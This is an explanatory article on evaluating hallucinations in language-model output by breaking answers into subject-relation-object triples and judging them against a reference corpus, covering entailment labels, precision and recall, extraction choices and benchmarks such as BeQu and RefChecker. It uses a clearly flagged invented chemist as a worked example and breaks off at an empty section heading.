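# Measuring hallucinated facts in language-model output by checking triples against a reference corpus

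## What the method measures and the terms it uses

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluently even when their statements are false or unfounded. Such statements are commonly called hallucinations. One of many ways to count them is to break a model's output into single factual claims and compare each claim with a fixed collection of texts, the reference corpus. The evaluator writes each claim as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Mara Lindqvist, born in, Uppsala). A second language model, the judge, then decides whether the corpus supports the triple.

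The method checks each claim separately because a long answer is rarely all right or all wrong. Suppose a model says that Mara Lindqvist, an invented Swedish architect, came from Uppsala, was born in 1931 and kept bees. An encyclopedia article confirms the birthplace, gives 1934 as the year of birth and doesn't mention bees. Marking the whole answer "wrong" would ignore the correct birthplace, while marking it "mostly right" would hide the wrong date and treat the beekeeping as settled, though the article neither confirms nor contradicts it. Even a sentence is too large a unit to check, because it can contain both supported and unsupported facts. *FActScore* (2023), an early method of this kind on which later benchmarks built, found such a mix in 40% of sentences from the ChatGPT of that time.

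### Truth, support and agreement with training data

One can ask whether the claim that Lindqvist was born in Uppsala is true, whether a given text supports it, and whether it agrees with the model's input and training data. These three questions can have different answers, and much of the confusion around the word "hallucination" comes from treating them as one.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a hallucination benchmark, distinguishes hallucination from factuality. It defines hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or input, and factuality as correctness against an outside source of truth. For example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 might be asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics. If it answers that they took place in Tokyo in 2021, it fails on factuality because the answer is out of date, but it does not hallucinate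 because the answer matches its training data. In another example, a user supplies a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document. A model that answers "Paris" names the real location but hallucinates because it contradicts its input.

Some papers use these terms differently. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) and *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) both classify conflicts with world knowledge as "factuality hallucination". They contrast this with "faithfulness hallucination", where the output departs from the text the user provided, such as when a summary adds a detail that the source lacks. Bang and colleagues object that these categories leave out consistency with training data, and that hallucination and poor factuality call for different remedies. A model that declines to answer when unsure will hallucinate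 less without knowing any more, whereas giving it documents to consult can improve its factuality. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) counts only confident errors as hallucinations. A plain triple doesn't record hedges such as "probably", so checking triples cannot separate a confident error from a hedged one unless the evaluator records the hedge elsewhere.

Checking triples against a corpus directly measures only whether the corpus supports them. Because the corpus is outside the model, the result is also evidence about factuality, but that evidence is only as reliable as the corpus. The article on Lindqvist may have the wrong year, or she may have kept bees even if the corpus doesn't support that claim. The check provides little information about whether the output agrees with the model's training data. Bang and colleagues excluded web search from their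 test of long answers because up-to-date results, though suited to testing factuality, make it harder to see whether an answer agrees with what the model learned. They used only Wikipedia, assuming that most current models had trained on it.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, argue that every measure of hallucination relies on some reference of this sort, though it usually goes unnamed. They imagine a model that reads a passage giving Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher in general question answering might not. Liu and colleagues want evaluators to specify what counts as the reference, how much of it the model could see, and which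 source takes precedence when two conflict. No complete reference exists for open-ended questions, so an evaluation can judge only "referential consistency" with a named and dated source, not absolute truth. A triple check measures this kind of consistency.

### Textual entailment and the three labels

The method borrows its definition of "support" from research on textual entailment, also known as natural language inference. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini set out the task in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005). *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, by Bentivogli, Clark and colleagues, gives the definition that became standard, in which a text T entails a hypothesis H when people who read T would ordinarily conclude from it that H is very probably true. In a triple check, T is the evidence and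 H is the triple.

This requires less certainty than logic does. One item in the 2005 contest paired a news sentence about a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed a cardinal with the hypothesis that the cardinal died in 1993. The organizers conceded that he could in theory have been wounded in the shootout and died in 1994, but they marked the hypothesis as entailed because no ordinary reader would take the sentence that way.

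Ordinary readers also use background knowledge to judge what a text entails. In *Defining Textual Entailment*, Korman, Mack and colleagues point out that "There are Algerians in Paris" entails "There are Algerians in France" for anyone who knows where Paris is, although the second sentence does not follow from the first by logic alone. They also show that some logical entailments are not textual entailments. A self-contradictory text logically implies every statement, and a short list of axioms logically implies theorems that no reader would see in it.

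An inference may draw on background knowledge, but it must also depend on the text. Bentivogli and colleagues rule that a text does not entail a hypothesis that is true regardless of the text. This matters for a triple check because the judge is a language model with a large store of facts. Even if the judge could supply Lindqvist's birthplace from its training, the correct label is "not supported" when the passages it is given do not mention a birthplace. High probability is not enough for entailment either. Korman and colleagues give the example of John, who enters a raffle with a million tickets. He has almost certainly lost, but the text does not establish who won. They therefore prefer to define entailment by what a typical reader would be justified in inferring outright, rather than by what a reader would think probable.

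Korman and colleagues also point out that adding text can remove an entailment, which affects any method that shows the judge only part of a corpus. For example, "The tree was happy" supports the claim that the tree was happy, but not if the next sentence is "But not really." A triple that one passage supports may therefore lose that support when the judge is shown a second passage.

Entailment also runs in only one direction. A text that says Lindqvist was born in Uppsala entails that she was born in Sweden, but a text that says only that she was born in Sweden does not entail that she was born in Uppsala.

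The 2005 contest allowed two answers, true and false, so a claim that the text refuted and a claim that the text never touched received the same mark. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015) separated them, with sentence pairs labelled for entailment, contradiction and independence, and triple checks use the same three-way scheme:

- Entailed: a reader of the evidence would infer that the triple is true.
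- Contradictory: the evidence shows the triple to be false.
- Neutral: the evidence neither supports nor refutes the triple.

Lindqvist's birthplace is entailed, her birth year is contradictory, and her beekeeping is neutral. Whether a neutral triple counts as a hallucination depends on the definition. Liu and colleagues classify an output as hallucinated only if at least one of its claims is false according to the reference, so an unknown claim does not qualify. Bang and colleagues, in their test of short factual questions, count unverifiable answers as hallucinations along with incorrect ones because each question has a known answer. That is reasonable when the evaluator wrote the questions from the reference, but much harder to defend for open-ended answers, where a model may mention anything.

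### Precision, recall and F1

The method combines the labels on individual triples into two scores, precision and recall. Generated triples come from the model being tested, and the evaluator extracts reference triples from the corpus. Precision is the share of generated triples that the corpus entails, and recall is the share of reference triples that the model's output entails.

precision = entailed generated triples ÷ all generated triples

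recall = entailed reference triples ÷ all reference triples

The judge's task is the same in both cases, but claim and evidence change places.

| Score | Claim | Evidence | What the judge decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | One generated triple | Passages from the corpus | Does the corpus entail this part of the output? |
| Recall | One reference triple | The model's generated triples | Does the output entail this part of the corpus? |

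Suppose the model produces 10 triples about Lindqvist, and the judge labels 7 entailed, 1 contradictory and 2 neutral. Precision is 7/10, or 0.70. If the corpus yields 20 reference triples and the model's output entails 6 of them, recall is 6/20, or 0.30. The remaining 30% of generated triples is not a rate of false statements, because only 1 of those 3 triples contradicts the corpus.

A specific triple can entail a vaguer one, but not the reverse, so the scores depend on whether the model or the corpus is more specific. If the model gives Lindqvist's birthplace as Sweden and the corpus gives Uppsala, the model's triple counts toward precision, but the Uppsala triple does not count as recalled. If the model gives Uppsala and the corpus gives only Sweden, the Sweden triple counts as recalled, but the model's triple is labeled neutral, so the model can lose precision by being more specific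 than the corpus.

Either score is easy to raise at the other's expense. A model that offers one very safe fact about each subject can reach perfect precision, and *FActScore*, which measures precision alone, acknowledges that a model may score higher by abstaining often or stating fewer facts. Evaluators therefore often report F1, the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

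For Lindqvist, F1 is 2 × 0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 1.00, or 0.42. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs. Precision of 0.90 with recall of 0.10 gives an F1 of 0.18, while their ordinary average is 0.50.

These names come from information retrieval, the study of search, where both fractions have the same numerator, the number of relevant documents that the search returned. Here the numerators are separate counts, 7 and 6 in the example. They can differ because one generated triple can entail several reference triples, and because a passage can support a generated triple even if nobody extracted a matching reference triple from it. F1 is still a usable summary, but here it does not measure the overlap between two sets.

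Some papers define "recall" differently. *FactCorrector* (2026) defines it as the number of supported claims divided by a fixed target K, capped at 1. Bang and colleagues use the same kind of measure with K set to 32. With that K, Lindqvist's 7 supported triples would score 7/32, or about 0.22, regardless of their content. The measure penalizes short answers. It needs no list of reference triples, but it cannot show whether the model left out the building that made her famous.

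### The steps in order, and a benchmark that carries them out

A full evaluation has six steps.

1. The evaluator chooses the subjects, such as people, places or events, on which to test the model.
2. For each subject the evaluator collects texts into a reference corpus and extracts reference triples from them.
3. The evaluator obtains generated triples, either by asking the model for triples outright or by letting it write prose and extracting them afterwards.
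4. For each generated triple, a search program retrieves the passages of the corpus most likely to bear on it, since the whole corpus is usually too long to put before the judge every time. The recall direction can often skip this step, because a model's triples about one subject make a short list.
5. The judge reads each triple with its evidence and assigns one of the three labels.
6. The evaluator counts the labels and computes precision, recall and F1.

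A mistake at any step shows up in the final score as a mistake by the model. If the search program misses the passage on Lindqvist's birthplace, a correct triple is marked neutral and precision falls.

The fullest current application is BeQu (*Beyond Questions*; Giordano and Razniewski, 2026), a benchmark that carries out all six steps. Giordano and Razniewski built it at TU Dresden and the research centre ScaDS.AI because tests with fixed questions cover only what their designers thought to ask, a fault they call availability bias. Such a test can miss much of a model's knowledge, and a high score does not show that the knowledge is broad. BeQu instead prompts a model for all its knowledge of a subject, such as Martin Luther King, rather than for a single fact such as his date of birth, and checks the output. Razniewski and other colleagues had already used open-ended prompting to extract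 a knowledge base of 100 million triples from a language model, at a cost of more than $10,000, but researchers had checked the accuracy of such collections only by looking up a small sample on the web. BeQu checks accuracy systematically, using 10,000 subjects from Wikipedia and a corpus of encyclopedia and web text for each. Because much of that text comes from web search, BeQu's scores concern factuality in Bang and colleagues' sense, not agreement with training data. Giordano and Razniewski ran the main tests on 20 models in September and October 2026, and none recovered more than about 35% of the reference triples.

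## Turning a model's output into triples

A second model, the extractor, can turn the tested model's prose into triples, or the tested model can be asked for triples directly. These methods test somewhat different behaviour. With either one, the score depends on how much information each claim contains as well as on whether it is true.

### Two sentences and six triples

Mara Lindqvist, so far an invented architect, is from here on an invented chemist. Suppose a model writes about her: "Mara Lindqvist, a chemist born in Uppsala in 1931, isolated the enzyme velase. She won the Aldén Prize in 1970." The person, the enzyme and the prize exist only for the sake of the example. An extractor could turn the two sentences into six triples:

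1. (Mara Lindqvist, occupation, chemist)
2. (Mara Lindqvist, born in, Uppsala)
3. (Mara Lindqvist, year of birth, 1931)
4. (Mara Lindqvist, isolated, velase)
5. (Mara Lindqvist, won, Aldén Prize)
6. (Mara Lindqvist's Aldén Prize, year, 1970)

The extractor has to replace "she" with a name because the judge will see each triple alone. The second sentence also links a person, a prize and a year, but a triple can hold only two of these and the relation between them. The extractor therefore uses two triples for the sentence, and the sixth triple has the award itself as its subject.

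The sixth triple presupposes the fifth. If there is no Aldén Prize, Lindqvist cannot have won it in 1970, so one invented fact produces two unsupported triples. If the corpus supports the other four, precision is 4/6, or 0.67. An extractor that put the year in the relation, as (Mara Lindqvist, won in 1970, Aldén Prize), would produce five triples from the same text, for a precision of 4/5, or 0.80. But if the prize were real and only the year wrong, the five-triple version would mark the whole award as an error, while the six-triple version would still count the award as correct.

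*DecMetrics* (2025), a proposal for scoring the quality of such splits, points out that two extractors will score the same claim differently if they divide it into different numbers of parts. In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) ran three published splitting methods on the same ChatGPT answers. One produced an average of 5.1 claims per answer and another produced 8.7. Precision scores from two evaluations are therefore comparable only if both used the same extractor with the same instructions.

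### The first version: fixed relations and exact matching

Scoring generated text with triples goes back to work at Google Brain on automatic summaries. Goodrich, Rao and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing The Factual Accuracy of Generated Text*, wanted a score that would fall when a summary got a fact wrong. The usual measure, ROUGE, counts the words or word sequences that a summary shares with a reference summary. If the reference reads "Brad Pitt was born in 1963" and the summary reads "Brad Pitt was born in 1961", five of the six words match, and ROUGE-1, which counts single words, gives 0.83. The two triples differ, so comparing them gives 0.

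Goodrich and colleagues' method extracts triples from both texts and looks for identical ones. This works only if the same fact always produces the same triple. Earlier OpenIE extraction tools took the relation from the wording of the sentence, so "Person was born in that town" and "That town is the birthplace of Person" gave triples with different subjects and different relations. Goodrich and colleagues avoided this by training a neural network to read a text and write out its triples in one pass, using only a fixed list of relations from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia.

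They also had to deal with claims that the reference summary could not settle. They dropped these before scoring and kept a generated triple only if the reference contained a triple with the same subject and the same relation:

factual accuracy = generated triples identical to a reference triple ÷ generated triples whose subject and relation also occur in the reference

To test whether the score reflected errors, Goodrich and colleagues corrupted the opening sections of Wikipedia articles by replacing dates, places and people with others of the same kind from the same text. For example, they replaced Barack Obama's birth date and birthplace with the date and city of his wedding. Compared with the originals, the corrupted texts still scored 97.08 out of 100 on ROUGE-1 and 87.26 on the comparison of OpenIE triples, but 65.44 with the one-pass extractor.

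Whether 65.44 is a good score depends on how one reads the target. Goodrich and colleagues list an "expected accuracy" of 30.97, and by that figure the extractor detected only half of the damage. But they define the figure as the number of corrupted facts divided by all facts, which is an error rate. If that definition is right, the correct accuracy is 69.03, and the extractor came close to it. On both readings, ROUGE hardly detected the changes. The triple-based method had a smaller advantage on real summaries. Four people rated 30 summaries from all parts of Wikipedia, and the best triple-based score had a correlation of 0.453 with their ratings, against 0.435 for the best version of ROUGE.

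Exact matching needs no judge, but it fails in several ways that a judge of entailment can avoid. One problem is wording, and Goodrich and colleagues name "wife/husband" in place of "spouse" as a difficulty for their extractor. Another is level of detail, because (Mara Lindqvist, born in, Sweden) never equals (Mara Lindqvist, born in, Uppsala), although the second entails the first. Relations with several values cause a third problem. If the reference calls Lindqvist a chemist and the summary calls her a teacher, the subject and relation agree but the objects differ, so the formula counts an error, though she may well have been both.

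The fixed list and the filter also exclude some claims from scoring. The list excludes any claim whose relation is not on it. The filter discards the Aldén Prize claim if the reference has no triple about an award to Lindqvist, and the model then scores 4 out of 4, as if it had never made the prize up. Discarding such claims was defensible for summaries, where the reference was a single short text that could not be expected to cover everything. In a test of what a model invents, it removes many of the inventions. Later methods let the extractor phrase relations freely, give the triple and the evidence to a judge, and keep unsettled claims under the label "neutral".

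### Extracting triples from prose

RefChecker, a system from Amazon, is the clearest example of the later kind. Hu, Ru and colleagues (2024), in *REFCHECKER*, give a language model a question and the tested model's answer, and prompt it to extract all the triples in the answer. They include the question because an answer can be too short to understand alone. In one of the prompt's two worked examples, the question is how many years Andre Weiss spent at the University of Dijon, and the whole answer is "11 years". The example triple is (Andre Weiss at University of Dijon in Paris, duration, 11 years), which takes everything but the number from the question. Its subject is a whole phrase, and no fixed list of relations would have produced this triple.

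The prompt also tells the extractor to ignore truth. It describes the task as extraction and adds, "DO NOT care about whether the content of the candidate answer is factual". The extractor needs this instruction because it is itself a language model and may correct what it reads. If the model under test gives Lindqvist's birth year as 1931 and the extractor has learned that it was 1934, correcting the year would remove an error that the evaluator wants to count, and so raise the score. *DecMetrics* warns that extracted claims can be true yet differ from the original claim. An extractor that leaves out claims it finds doubtful would also raise the score.

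An evaluator can measure an extractor's mistakes by comparing its triples with the text alone. The extractor's precision is the share of its triples that faithfully render the text, and its recall is the share of the text's claims that it turned into triples. When Hu, Ru and colleagues had people check 30 samples, GPT-4 reached a precision of 98.2% and a recall of 92.2%, Claude 2 reached 97.4% and 94.5%, and the open model Mixtral reached 87.6% and 85.5%. A larger automatic evaluation, which used GPT-4 Turbo instead of human checkers, gave lower figures, 92.4% and 88.6% for GPT-4. All of these models date from 2023.

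A newer check suggests that extraction now rarely distorts an answer outright. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the authors read 410 claims extracted from 15 answers and found one that misstated the answer. Another 13 (3.2%) were correct but made sense only with the surrounding text, usually because of something like an unresolved "she". Those claims were short sentences, which are easier to write faithfully than triples, and the people checking them had built the system. Even so, the information that a faithful triple leaves out is probably now a more serious concern than distortion.

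Omissions are harder to notice than distortions, because a claim the extractor skips never reaches the judge. If the skipped claims are true as often as the rest, precision stays the same, but recall falls because the model appears to have said less than it did.

### Asking the model for triples

In BeQu, the model under test writes the triples itself, so there is no extractor on the model's side. Giordano and Razniewski use a prompt from GPTKB, the earlier project that extracted 100 million triples from a language model. With it, they ask the model to act as an expert in building knowledge bases and to list every fact it knows about a given subject as triples. They tell the model that very popular subjects may call for 50 to 100 facts or more, and obscure ones for as few as 5 or 10. If the model does not know the subject, it should return an empty list. Every list about a named subject must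 contain at least one triple with the relation "instanceOf", which states what kind of thing the subject is, and a relation with several objects must be written as one triple per object.

Asking the model to write triples directly removes extraction errors. There is no prose to misread, so any unsupported triple is the model's own. This also takes one call to the model instead of two. However, the results then depend partly on the instructions given to the model.

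Models have explicit permission to decline by returning an empty list, and they use it differently. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people in one part of BeQu and for at most 16 of 100 subjects in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski interpret this as deliberate abstention about people, perhaps a by-product of safety training, rather than ignorance. Low recall on people may therefore reflect a model's reluctance to make claims about them as much as a lack of knowledge. Permitting empty lists also makes it possible to test models on subjects that do not exist. BeQu includes 100 of these, such as the Valdora Strait, and any triple a model returns for them is invented.

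The suggested numbers work in the opposite direction. If a model can produce only three correct facts about Lindqvist, but the prompt suggests 5 or 10 for an obscure subject, it may make up the rest. Giordano and Razniewski expected the suggested range to affect the balance between precision and recall, and varied it in a separate experiment. The required "instanceOf" triple has a smaller effect. For a real person, (Mara Lindqvist, instanceOf, human) is easy to get right. It adds up to 0.10 to precision in a list of ten triples but only 0.02 in a list of fifty, so it favours models that produce short lists.

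LMCRAWL, an older method that BeQu also tries, first asks the model which relations matter for a subject and then asks for the objects of each relation, allowing "don't know" as an answer. Variants of the GPTKB prompt impose the vocabulary of Wikidata or of Schema.org, a standard for describing web pages, which makes the relations similar to the fixed ones used in 2019. The choice of prompt changes precision and recall considerably.

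Prose is closer than directly prompted triples to what users see. In an ordinary answer, the model determines how much to write, mentions some facts only in passing, as the birth year in "a chemist born in Uppsala in 1931", and can express uncertainty. A model prompted for triples is instead filling in database entries. Giordano and Razniewski cite evidence that models express different knowledge in artificial test requests than in ordinary ones, and they describe their own results as facts about output, which is one of several ways to define what a model knows. An evaluator studying how far to trust a chatbot's biographies should therefore extract triples from biographies it writes. Direct prompting is better for surveying what a model can state about thousands of subjects, because every model gets the same task and its output can be scored without an extractor. BeQu also uses extraction,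 but only for its reference triples, which another model draws from encyclopedia and web text.

### How finely to cut

Triples are among the smallest units anyone checks. Hu, Ru and colleagues tested whether such small units help, using 2,100 answers from seven language models. They kept each answer whole and also split it into sentences, into "sub-sentences" (short statements like those *FActScore* uses) and into triples. Seven judges labelled the pieces. They gave each answer the worst label among its pieces, so one contradictory triple made the whole answer contradictory. They then compared the results with human labels using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels.

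| Judge | Whole answer | Sentence | Sub-sentence | Triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 55.9 | 56.7 | 47.5 | 58.8 |
| Claude 2 | 46.5 | 46.7 | 34.6 | 41.0 |
| Five smaller judges, mean | 45.9 | 52.7 | 50.1 | 57.1 |
| All seven, mean | 47.4 | 52.4 | 47.5 | 55.0 |

Hu, Ru and colleagues report that checking triples beats checking whole answers by about 10 points on average. The average is 7.7 points across all seven judges and 9.9 without Claude 2, which did worse with triples than with whole answers. Claude 2 tended to call unsettled claims contradictory, and under the worst-label rule, each extra piece gives such a judge another chance to mislabel the whole answer. Triples beat plain sentences by less, 2.6 points with Claude 2 and 4.0 without. The human annotators labelled triples, which may bias the comparison in favour of triples.

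The gain also depends heavily on the judge. The five smaller judges improved by between 10 and 13.5 points when they moved from whole answers to triples, while GPT-4 improved by only 2.9. *MiniCheck* (2024), which presents a small model for checking claims against documents, similarly found that splitting each claim into two to four parts left GPT-4's accuracy almost unchanged and multiplied the cost by two to four.

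Hu, Long and Wang turned this pattern into an explanation. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on supported and on unsupported texts, for which guessing gives 50. On claims taken from Wikipedia, splitting in the manner of *FActScore* raised a weak judge from 54.8 to 56.9 and lowered a stronger one from 80.0 to 71.1. Their account is that small claims are easier to judge, but each split can distort the text and each new claim needs its own search for evidence, which can fail. They write the net gain as

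gain = A(small) × (1 − E) − A(whole) × (1 − e)

where A is the judge's accuracy on small claims or on the whole text, e is the chance that a single search misleads the judge, and E is the combined chance of error from splitting and from all the searches. With invented numbers, let e be 0.05 and E 0.15. A weak judge with an accuracy of 0.60 on whole texts and 0.80 on small claims gains 0.68 − 0.57, or 0.11. A strong judge that goes from 0.88 to 0.92 loses about 0.05. Hu, Long and Wang did not measure E directly, so the formula organizes their results and does not predict new ones. They did vary the amount of splitting, on 3,000 texts of one to nine sentences, and found the best results when the number of pieces did not exceed the number of sentences.

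Work since then has focused less on the number of pieces and more on the evidence for each piece. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) had GPT-3.5 split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims and checked the result by hand. Annotators then marked the sentences in news articles that bore on each small claim and labelled the claim true, false or unverified. When the model Qwen3-14B received each small claim with its own evidence and correct label, its F1 on the whole rumours rose from 0.564 without splitting to 0.627. When it instead received the full set of articles after every small claim, the gain was only 0.023, which could be due to chance. On another collection, MMM-Fact, which had neither matched evidence nor labels for the small claims, splitting lowered F1 from 0.755 to 0.688. Much of the first gain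 depended on the labels, since matched evidence without them gave an F1 of 0.549, slightly worse than not splitting.

Papers disagree about whether splitting claims into smaller parts improves fact-checking. *CREDENCE* (2026), which proposes formal limits on splitting, says two earlier systems, ProgramFC and SAFE, showed that it does. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) reports that splitting lowered performance on numerical claims, mainly because some sub-questions were about side issues and drew the model's reasoning away from the number in dispute.

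Most of these experiments produce one verdict on a whole text, whereas a triple check reports the share of triples with each label. A single false alarm among fifty triples therefore changes precision by 0.02 instead of overturning a verdict. This makes the case against splitting weaker for a triple check, which needs some splitting to produce triples at all. The findings on evidence still apply. A judge that receives the same long block of text with every triple faces the same problem as Qwen3-14B did with the repeated articles, which is a good reason to retrieve passages for each triple separately.

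Splitting also requires deciding which statements should become triples. *FActScore* splits everything, while VeriScore, which Song, Kim and Iyyer introduced in 2024, extracts only claims that evidence could verify. Hu, Long and Wang show the difference on a passage about the Sukhoi Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft. The passage ends by saying that the aircraft's success will depend on factors such as its performance in combat. The *FActScore* method extracts eight claims, including "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which is hard to interpret alone. VeriScore extracts five, none of them from the closing sentence.

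For a precision score, the restriction is usually sensible. If a model calls Lindqvist "a remarkable chemist", no corpus can verify "remarkable", and a triple for it would most likely be labelled neutral and lower the score for a harmless phrase. But the filter may also drop content that matters. Hu, Long and Wang used GPT-4o to classify the faults and found that *FActScore* mostly split claims too finely and repeated them, while VeriScore tended to leave out context. Some of these faults can be fixed. When they showed the extractor its faults and let it try again, balanced accuracy with the *FActScore* method on one set of ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9 to 67.0.

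### What a triple leaves out

A triple has only three slots, so even a careful extractor loses some of what a sentence says, most often the time it refers to. Hu, Ru and colleagues give the example (Trump, president of, US), which was true in 2018 and false in 2022. It became true again in January 2025. A judge with passages from several years will find evidence for and against the triple, even when the model's output and the corpus are both correct.

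Extraction can also drop conditions. "Velase breaks down starch only above 60 degrees" easily becomes (velase, breaks down, starch). If, according to the corpus, velase leaves starch untouched at room temperature, the judge may label the triple contradictory, even though the model's original sentence agrees with the corpus.

Negation is a problem mainly for extractors limited to a fixed set of relations. Goodrich and colleagues say their extractor might fail to handle a relation negated with "not". Wikidata has a relation for where someone studied but none for where someone did not, so an extractor limited to Wikidata's relations will either drop the claim "Lindqvist never studied in Uppsala" or record that she did study there. An extractor that words relations freely can write (Mara Lindqvist, never studied in, Uppsala), and the only remaining risk is that it omits the "never".

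Attribution is harder to preserve. Suppose the model writes, "Her brother claimed that Lindqvist spoke nine languages." The triple (Mara Lindqvist, spoke, nine languages) treats the brother's claim as the model's own, and the corpus may well contradict it. The triple (Lindqvist's brother, claimed, that she spoke nine languages) keeps the attribution, but its object is a whole clause, which loses the simplicity that was the reason for using triples. Dates and conditions can be preserved in the same way, with the same loss of simplicity.

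A longer triple cannot preserve the links between claims, because a link does not belong to any single claim. "Lindqvist isolated velase and won the Aldén Prize for it" and "Lindqvist won the Aldén Prize, which paid for the work that led to velase" yield nearly the same triples but reverse cause and effect. If the extractor leaves out the causal link, every remaining triple can be true while the account is false.

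Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test called MontageLie from such accounts. They split summaries of books and television episodes into events, shuffled the events within each summary, and had GPT-4o-mini write a fluent new summary in the shuffled order without adding or changing any event. In their example, a man named Mike is violent towards Amy, who then leaves him and goes out with John. The rearranged version puts the outing first, so that it seems to provoke the violence. MontageLie has 1,303 sources, each with a correct summary and false ones at four levels of difficulty.

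Zheng and colleagues used AUC-ROC to measure how well various methods distinguished correct summaries from false ones. AUC-ROC is the percentage chance that a method scores a randomly chosen correct summary above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 50. Checking fact by fact, as in *FActScore*, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, scored 50.45. The same model scored 64.23 when it read the whole summary at once. They then added a step to fact-by-fact checking that separates events from lasting attributes and compares the order of the events with the source. This raised the score to 65.25, so tracking order recovered what was lost by splitting the summary into facts, but added little more.

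## Building the reference corpus and retrieving passages from it

A judge can compare a triple only with the text it receives, so the choice of text determines what the score measures. *RAGCHECKER* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows this for systems that search a document collection and write an answer from what they find. It splits each answer into claims and compares every claim with a correct answer written beforehand and with the passages the system retrieved. Precision, which measures correctness, is the share of claims that the correct answer entails, and faithfulness is the share that the retrieved passages entail. A claim is called a hallucination if neither text entails it, and self-knowledge if only the correct answer does, because the model must then have supplied it from memory.

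Suppose such a system reads a memorial page about Mara Lindqvist and then produces the six triples from the previous section. The page covers her profession, birthplace and birth year, which it gives as 1931. The correct answer gives the year as 1933, includes velase and does not mention a prize.

| Triple | Correct answer entails it | Memorial page entails it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Mara Lindqvist, occupation, chemist) | Yes | Yes | Correct and faithful |
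| (Mara Lindqvist, born in, Uppsala) | Yes | Yes | Correct and faithful |
| (Mara Lindqvist, year of birth, 1931) | No | Yes | Faithful but incorrect |
| (Mara Lindqvist, isolated, velase) | Yes | No | Self-knowledge |
| (Mara Lindqvist, won, Aldén Prize) | No | No | Hallucination |
| (Mara Lindqvist's Aldén Prize, year, 1970) | No | No | Hallucination |

Correctness and faithfulness are both 3/6, or 0.50, but they count different triples. The hallucination rate is 2/6, or 0.33.

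The two references can give very different scores. When GPT-4 answered questions from passages that a word-matching search had found, the correct answers entailed 61.0% of its claims and the retrieved passages entailed 87.9%. Only 8.7% of its claims were entailed by neither, which is how Ru and colleagues define hallucinations. More than three quarters of the claims that failed against the correct answer therefore had support in the passages. Some of those claims may be true, because a correct answer of limited length can leave out true facts.

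A model tested in BeQu reads no passages, so its output can't be checked for faithfulness to them. Instead, the reference corpus serves as a proxy for the correct answer. If the memorial page gets into that corpus, it becomes evidence for the wrong birth year.

### BeQu's subjects and documents

Giordano and Razniewski drew subjects at random from Wikipedia article titles. They kept a subject only if its article had at least 2,000 characters, its Wikidata page had at least 10 statements, and its title did not lead to a disambiguation page, which lists things that share a name. Meta's language model Llama 4 Scout then scored each subject from 1 to 5 on how informative it was, how unambiguous its name was, and how well it would serve as a factual reference. They removed subjects with any score below 3 and continued until they had 10,000 subjects.

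Giordano and Razniewski compared Llama's scores with human ratings and found that the two differed by 0.91 points on average, with Llama's usually higher. They regard this as an advantage, because a model has information about more obscure subjects than a person does and so will keep more of them in the set. That makes sense for the informativeness scores but less for the ambiguity scores. If a person would score a name 2 for ambiguity and the model scores it 3, the name stays, and web pages about others with the same name can enter the corpus. The filters left mostly minor subjects. About 62% have fewer than 20 Wikidata statements, and only 5% have 50 or more. None is truly obscure, though, since each has a Wikipedia article of some length.

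In March 2026, Giordano and Razniewski collected a small corpus for each of the 10,000 subjects. Each corpus contains the subject's full Wikipedia article and up to 20 documents from the search engine Brave. There are 152,808 of these web documents, or about 15 per subject. Most of the reference is web text, because the web documents add about 19,000 words per subject and the average Wikipedia article has only 623. The web documents come from 36,346 domains. Wikipedia and Wikidata pages make up 21% of the documents, and no other domain exceeds 3%.

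Twenty web documents do not contain all the information the web has on a subject. Giordano and Razniewski took 100 random subjects and extended each corpus from 20 web documents to as many as 200, the search engine's limit. Llama 4 Scout extracted triples from each added batch, and a second model, GPT-OSS-120B, identified those that added information to the triples already collected. On average, the 20-document corpus held 55% of the information in a 50-document corpus and 41% of that in a 200-document corpus. At these rates, if the first 20 documents contain 100 distinct facts, the next 30 add about 82 and the next 150 add only about 62.

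These gaps lower precision. If the only evidence for a true triple is in the 60th search result, the judge labels the triple neutral, as it would an invented one. The loss is probably much smaller than one might infer from the 41%, because the facts a model gets right tend to be those that many pages repeat, and these are likely to appear in the first 20 documents.

Corpus size affects recall differently, because the corpus also supplies the list of reference triples (in BeQu, from the articles and the short search snippets). In the earlier case, the output entailed 6 of 20 reference triples, for a recall of 0.30. With 200 documents, the list would grow to about 49. To keep its score, the output would need to entail 9 of the 29 additional triples, which are likely to be less well known than the first 20. If it entails only 3 of them, recall falls to 9/49, or 0.18.

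A recall of 0.30 therefore means that the model's output covers 30% of the facts in one particular corpus. Giordano and Razniewski advise reading absolute recall in light of the measured coverage, and argue that the ranking of models remains sound because all are checked against the same corpus. This argument is weaker for precision, because a model that outputs rare facts will have more true triples missing from the corpus than one that outputs mostly familiar facts.

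### A fixed corpus or a live search

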